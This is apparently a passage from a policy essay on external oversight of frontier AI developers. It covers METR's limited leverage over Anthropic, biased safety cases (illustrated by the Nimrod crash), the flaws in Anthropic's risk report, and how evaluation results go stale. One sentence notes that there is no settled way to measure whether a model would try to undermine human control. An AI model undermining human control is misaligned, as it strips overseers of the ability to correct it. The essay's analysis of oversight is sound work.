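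Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, disputes that METR can hold Anthropic to account. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers. METR's criticism of Anthropic's reports shows that it is willing to disagree in public, but not what it would do if Anthropic threatened to end its access.

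### Cases written to fit their conclusions

A company that writes a safety case usually already wants to deploy the system, so it has a reason to look harder for evidence that the system is safe than for evidence that it isn't. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. A 2009 review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people responsible for the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of service, and that about 40 per cent of the hazards were still unresolved.

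METR (2026) found a much milder example in Anthropic's February risk report, in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests, but did not think the report's evidence could establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. The same argument could have led to a wrong conclusion about a more capable model.

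A structured case at least makes a weak step easier to find, as METR's review shows. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside assessors should try to verify or falsify developers' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that this can work yet. She argues that companies don't make structured, standardised claims that can be cleanly falsified, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control. Apollo's proposal would work better for mammogram software, because the developer can set a pass mark before the trial and an outsider can check whether the software met it.

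### Approvals that go out of date

Anthropic's August report assessed its models as of 15 July, but METR's first review of it appeared 14 weeks after that date, on 20 October. If a company released a new version every six weeks, two newer versions would be in use by then.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. This would shorten the delay, but the latest quarterly report would still be about six weeks old on average. Pre-agreed plans like the FDA's can avoid the delay when the maker can foresee a change and test it against a fixed standard. They would be much less useful for a general-purpose model that gains an ability nobody planned.

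Reviewing every update before its release would have drawbacks too, because users would be left with older versions that may perform worse, as the first version of Epic's sepsis model did.
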